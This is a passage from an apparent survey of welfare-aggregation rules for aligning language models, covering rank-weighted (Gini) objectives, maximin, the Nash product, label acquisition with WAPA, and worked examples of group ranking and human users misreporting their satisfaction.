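| *MaxMin-RLHF* | Groups' expected rewards | Limit of rank weights, with all weight on the lowest |
| Nash product | Positive rewards | Absolute, with a logarithm |
| Bakker and colleagues | Predicted agreement | Absolute, with the plain sum and maximin as limits |

Maximin is also the limit of power transforms as priority grows, so a developer who uses it has not chosen between the families.

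Two methods have names that suggest the Nash product, but neither uses it to distribute welfare between users. In "Nash learning from human feedback", which Halpern and colleagues also survey, the system looks for a policy whose responses do as well as possible against the strongest rival policy. The minimum is over rival policies, not over people, so it gives no priority to the worse off. *GTAlign* (2025) trains on the square root of the product of the user's welfare and the language model's. That is an absolute objective, but its only two parties are the user and the model.

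### Alignment in impact space

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* studies which effects a model can have on people instead of how to set its parameters. It assumes that each person's utility is a weighted sum of a response's features. Suppose a question has two possible responses, and the first is 2 units more detailed and 1 unit less polite than the second. The model's impact on that question is this difference multiplied by (*p* − 0.5), where *p* is the probability that it chooses the first response. Always choosing the first gives an impact of +1 for detail and −0.5 for politeness. Compared with a random choice, someone who gives both features a weight of 1 gains 0.5, while someone who gives detail a weight of 1 and politeness a weight of 4 loses 1. The model's overall impact is the average over all the questions it will face.

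The central theorem is that the achievable impacts form a convex, flat-sided solid, and that each impact in its interior comes from exactly one setting of the parameters, if settings that these questions can't distinguish are counted as one. Each person's welfare is linear in the impact, so maximising average welfare is a linear program. A designer can also require that nobody's welfare fall below a chosen floor. The solution then maximises a weighted sum of welfare in which only people held at the floor get extra weight. Setting the highest floor that everyone can meet at once gives maximin.

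The paper doesn't consider rank weights, but Tu and colleagues' linear program could maximise a rank-weighted score over the same solid. However, because the paper measures welfare relative to a random choice between responses, the lowest rank would go to whoever benefits least from the model, even if that person has an excellent life.

If the training questions resemble those in use, a model trained on pooled labels affects everyone, on average, as if it answered each question by drawing a labeller at random and following that person's choice. If each labeller supplies the same share of the labels, this approaches an equal lottery over whose favourite answer to give as labellers' choices become perfectly consistent. The researchers estimated the loss from that lottery in four domains by fitting preferences to real choices. In the table, the majority margin is the average gap between the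 shares of people favouring each option, and accuracy is how often the fitted preferences predicted choices the researchers had held back.

| Domain | Accuracy | Majority margin | Average welfare lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 87.8% | 0.66 | 15.7% |
| Language-model responses | 74.5% | 0.60 | 26.0% |
| Food donations | 79.5% | 0.52 | 31.0% |
| Trolley problems | 60.1% | 0.41 | 41.8% |

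The loss is relative to the policy with the highest average. It grows as people disagree more, but the trolley figure is doubtful because the fitted preferences had an average log loss of 1.005 there, worse than the 0.69 from predicting every choice at fifty-fifty. Some of the apparent disagreement may be estimation error.

The data on language-model responses cover 2,387 annotators. Pooled training, the lottery and the highest-average policy all left some of them worse off than random choices would. Floors removed those losses but lowered the average, and most of the drop came from accommodating a small number of people. The researchers calculated all these figures from fitted preferences and did not train a language model on any of the rules.

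### Whose labels to collect

Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, trained language models and used a welfare objective at an earlier stage. Human labels are expensive, so developers often have an AI system guess how people would choose. Its guesses are better for some people than for others, so a developer with a budget for real labels has to decide whose to buy.

In this paper, a person's utility is one minus the average squared error in the labels that represent them. The objective adds 0.5 to each utility, applies a power transform and takes a weighted sum, so it belongs to the absolute family. The method, WAPA, estimates which label would raise the objective most, acquires it, updates that person's utility and repeats. The paper proves that this greedy procedure finds the best possible set of labels for the estimated objective, and that, under certain conditions,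 a steep enough transform selects the maximin allocation.

The experiments used simulated people with synthetic preferences and a budget of 20% of all comparisons. The table gives the mean label quality in per cent, followed by the "tail", which is the mean for the worst-represented tenth.

| Labels | Africa | Asia | North America | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI guesses only | 81.9, 77.1 | 81.3, 77.4 | 81.8, 77.6 | 81.5, 77.9 |
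| 20% bought at random | 85.5, 81.8 | 85.0, 81.7 | 85.5, 82.3 | 85.2, 82.3 |
| WAPA, maximising the mean | 90.4, 87.5 | 89.8, 87.1 | 90.2, 87.8 | 90.1, 87.1 |
| WAPA, with priority | 90.2, 87.1 | 89.7, 86.8 | 90.0, 87.2 | 90.0, 87.1 |

Maximising the plain mean already raised the tail by 9 to 10.5 points. The last row uses a steep transform (power −5) but also doubles the weight of a randomly chosen tenth of the population. This doubling draws labels away from everyone else, which explains why the tail fell in three of the four collections. Changing only the transform raised the tail by 0.08 to 0.29 points.

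Even a power of −5 gives little priority to the worst off here because the utilities are so close together. Before any purchases in the Africa collection, someone at the tail's average counts only about 1.25 times as much as someone at the overall average. The Gini weights would give the bottom tenth 1.9 times the average weight however small the gaps were. The two families would therefore behave quite differently in this case, but nobody has tested the comparison.

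Ding and colleagues then trained a policy on each set of labels and measured how well it predicted people's preferences. With priority, WAPA recovered 75% to 86% of the mean improvement that a full set of true labels would have brought over AI guesses, and 72% to 105% of the tail improvement. Varying the welfare setting in two of the collections made little difference. It changed each measure by at most 0.13 points for people in the training data, while WAPA's advantage over buying labels at random was at least 0.37 points. Utility here means accurate representation, so priority goes to people whose preferences are hard to guess, who need not be badly off in any other way.

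### The nearest uses of rank weights

The tail score is a crude rank-weighted average, with equal weights on the bottom tenth and none on anyone else. It lies between the average and maximin, and Ding and colleagues use it only to evaluate trained language models. Gains to the other nine-tenths don't affect it, so it violates strong Pareto. Averaging it with the mean would fix that and produce a proper rank-weighted objective, with a weight of 5.5 for each person in the bottom tenth and 0.5 for everyone else, relative to the average weight. Evaluations more often report only the average and the minimum. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), for example, uses average and minimum alignment scores to compare ways of combining preferences.

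*LEMUR* (2026) comes closest to the rank-weighted formula. It trains agents on the preferences of several "teachers" and reports the generalized Gini welfare of the best compromise it finds, with the largest weight on the worst-off teacher. It scored higher than the rival method PbMORL. But its agents control a simulated running animal, and they did not optimise the score, which the paper presents as an extra diagnostic.

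*Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025) asks 20 language models to distribute tasks in a simulated community and measures the return on investment and the Gini coefficient. Most models favoured productivity, which led to severe inequality, and limits on output length or social pressure in the prompt easily changed their allocations. The benchmark would give each model a rank-weighted score if it measured recipients' average welfare instead of return on investment and multiplied that average by one minus the Gini coefficient of their welfare.

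### Three groups and two policies

Suppose a developer can fine-tune a model in two ways, and its users fall into three groups. Everyone in a group has the same utility, and utilities can be compared across groups.

| Group | Share of users | Policy P | Policy Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10% | 20 | 30 |
| Medium | 30% | 60 | 55 |
| Large | 60% | 80 | 70 |

| Rule | Score of P | Score of Q | Choice |
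|---|---|---|---|
| Average over users | 68 | 61.5 | P |
| Average over groups | 53.3 | 51.7 | P |
| Maximin | 20 | 30 | Q |
| Gini weights, ranking groups | 40 | 42.8 | Q |
| Gini weights, ranking persons | 59.6 | 55.7 | P |

Gini weights give the same result as maximin when applied to groups and the same result as the average when applied to individuals. Ranking groups gives the small group 5/9 of the total weight although it contains only a tenth of the users, so each of its members counts 30 times as much as a member of the large group. Ranking individuals reduces that ratio to about 3 to 1.

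Ranking groups also makes the result depend on how the developer divides people into groups. If the developer splits the large group into three equal subgroups, the five groups' weights are 9/25, 7/25, 5/25, 3/25 and 1/25. Policy P now wins by 52.8 to 51.4, although nobody's utility under either policy has changed. Ranking individuals avoids this because splitting a group doesn't change its members' places in the ordering.

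Group averages can also hide the people who most need priority. The large group's 80 points under P could be an average of 5 for a sixth of its members and 95 for the rest. That sixth has as many people as the whole small group and is worse off, but *MaxMin-RLHF* would count them in the best-off group. Buchak's reasons for rank weights concern individual lives, so they support ranking people rather than groups.

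The case for ranking groups instead of individuals is mainly practical. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) lists the whole population, a country or region, and a subgroup, but not the individual, as possible sources of the judgements that define success. Most annotators provide too few comparisons for a reliable estimate of their own utility, so ranking individuals would put some people at the bottom because of measurement error, alongside those who are badly off. Averaging over a group reduces that error. A developer with only group data can still assign each member the group's average and rank persons, as the last row of the table does. This stops the weights from changing when a group splits into identical parts, but it can't show which members are worse off than their group's average.

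### Reporting low satisfaction

Rank weights also give users a reason to understate how well off they are. Suppose the utilities in the example belong to three users, Ann (20 under P, 30 under Q), Bob (60, 55) and Cecil (80, 70), and the system relies on their own reports. If everyone reports honestly, a system using Gini weights chooses Q. Cecil prefers P, so he understates his utility by 50 points under both policies, reporting 30 for P and 20 for Q. He now appears to be the worst off under Q, and the system chooses P because it scores 27.8 to Q's 27.2. Cecil gains 10 points and Ann, who really is the worst off, loses 10.

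Cecil reported the difference between the policies truthfully and lied only about his level. Nobody could detect this lie from choices between pairs of responses, since they contain no information about levels. The same lie works against the Nash product, which would also select Q if the reports were honest. Rank weights do limit the damage, because once Cecil is at the bottom, claiming to be even worse off gives him no more weight. Under a logarithm, his influence keeps growing as his reports approach zero. In a large population with Gini weights, a median user who feigns misery can at most double their weight, but someone near the top can go from almost no weight to twice the average.

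Lying about levels can't change which option has the higher plain sum, but exaggerating differences can. The honest totals are 160 for P and 155 for Q, and Ann can switch the choice to Q by reporting 36 for it instead of 30. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* proves a similar result for pooled training. As long as labellers' choices are partly random, anyone can gain by choosing as if their preferences were stronger than they are. This incentive disappears if choices record only which response each person favours. Under several rules of this kind, including the lottery over labellers, no one can gain from a false report, but these rules discard the information about levels needed to give any priority to the worse off.

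How much this matters depends on who supplies the reports. Paid annotators who never use the model have little to gain from lying. Users whose ratings determine how the system treats them have more to gain, and some will report low satisfaction because they are harsh raters. A hospital could instead set its weights from clinical records. Patients would then gain nothing by feigning misery, but they could still exaggerate how much they prefer one appointment to another.
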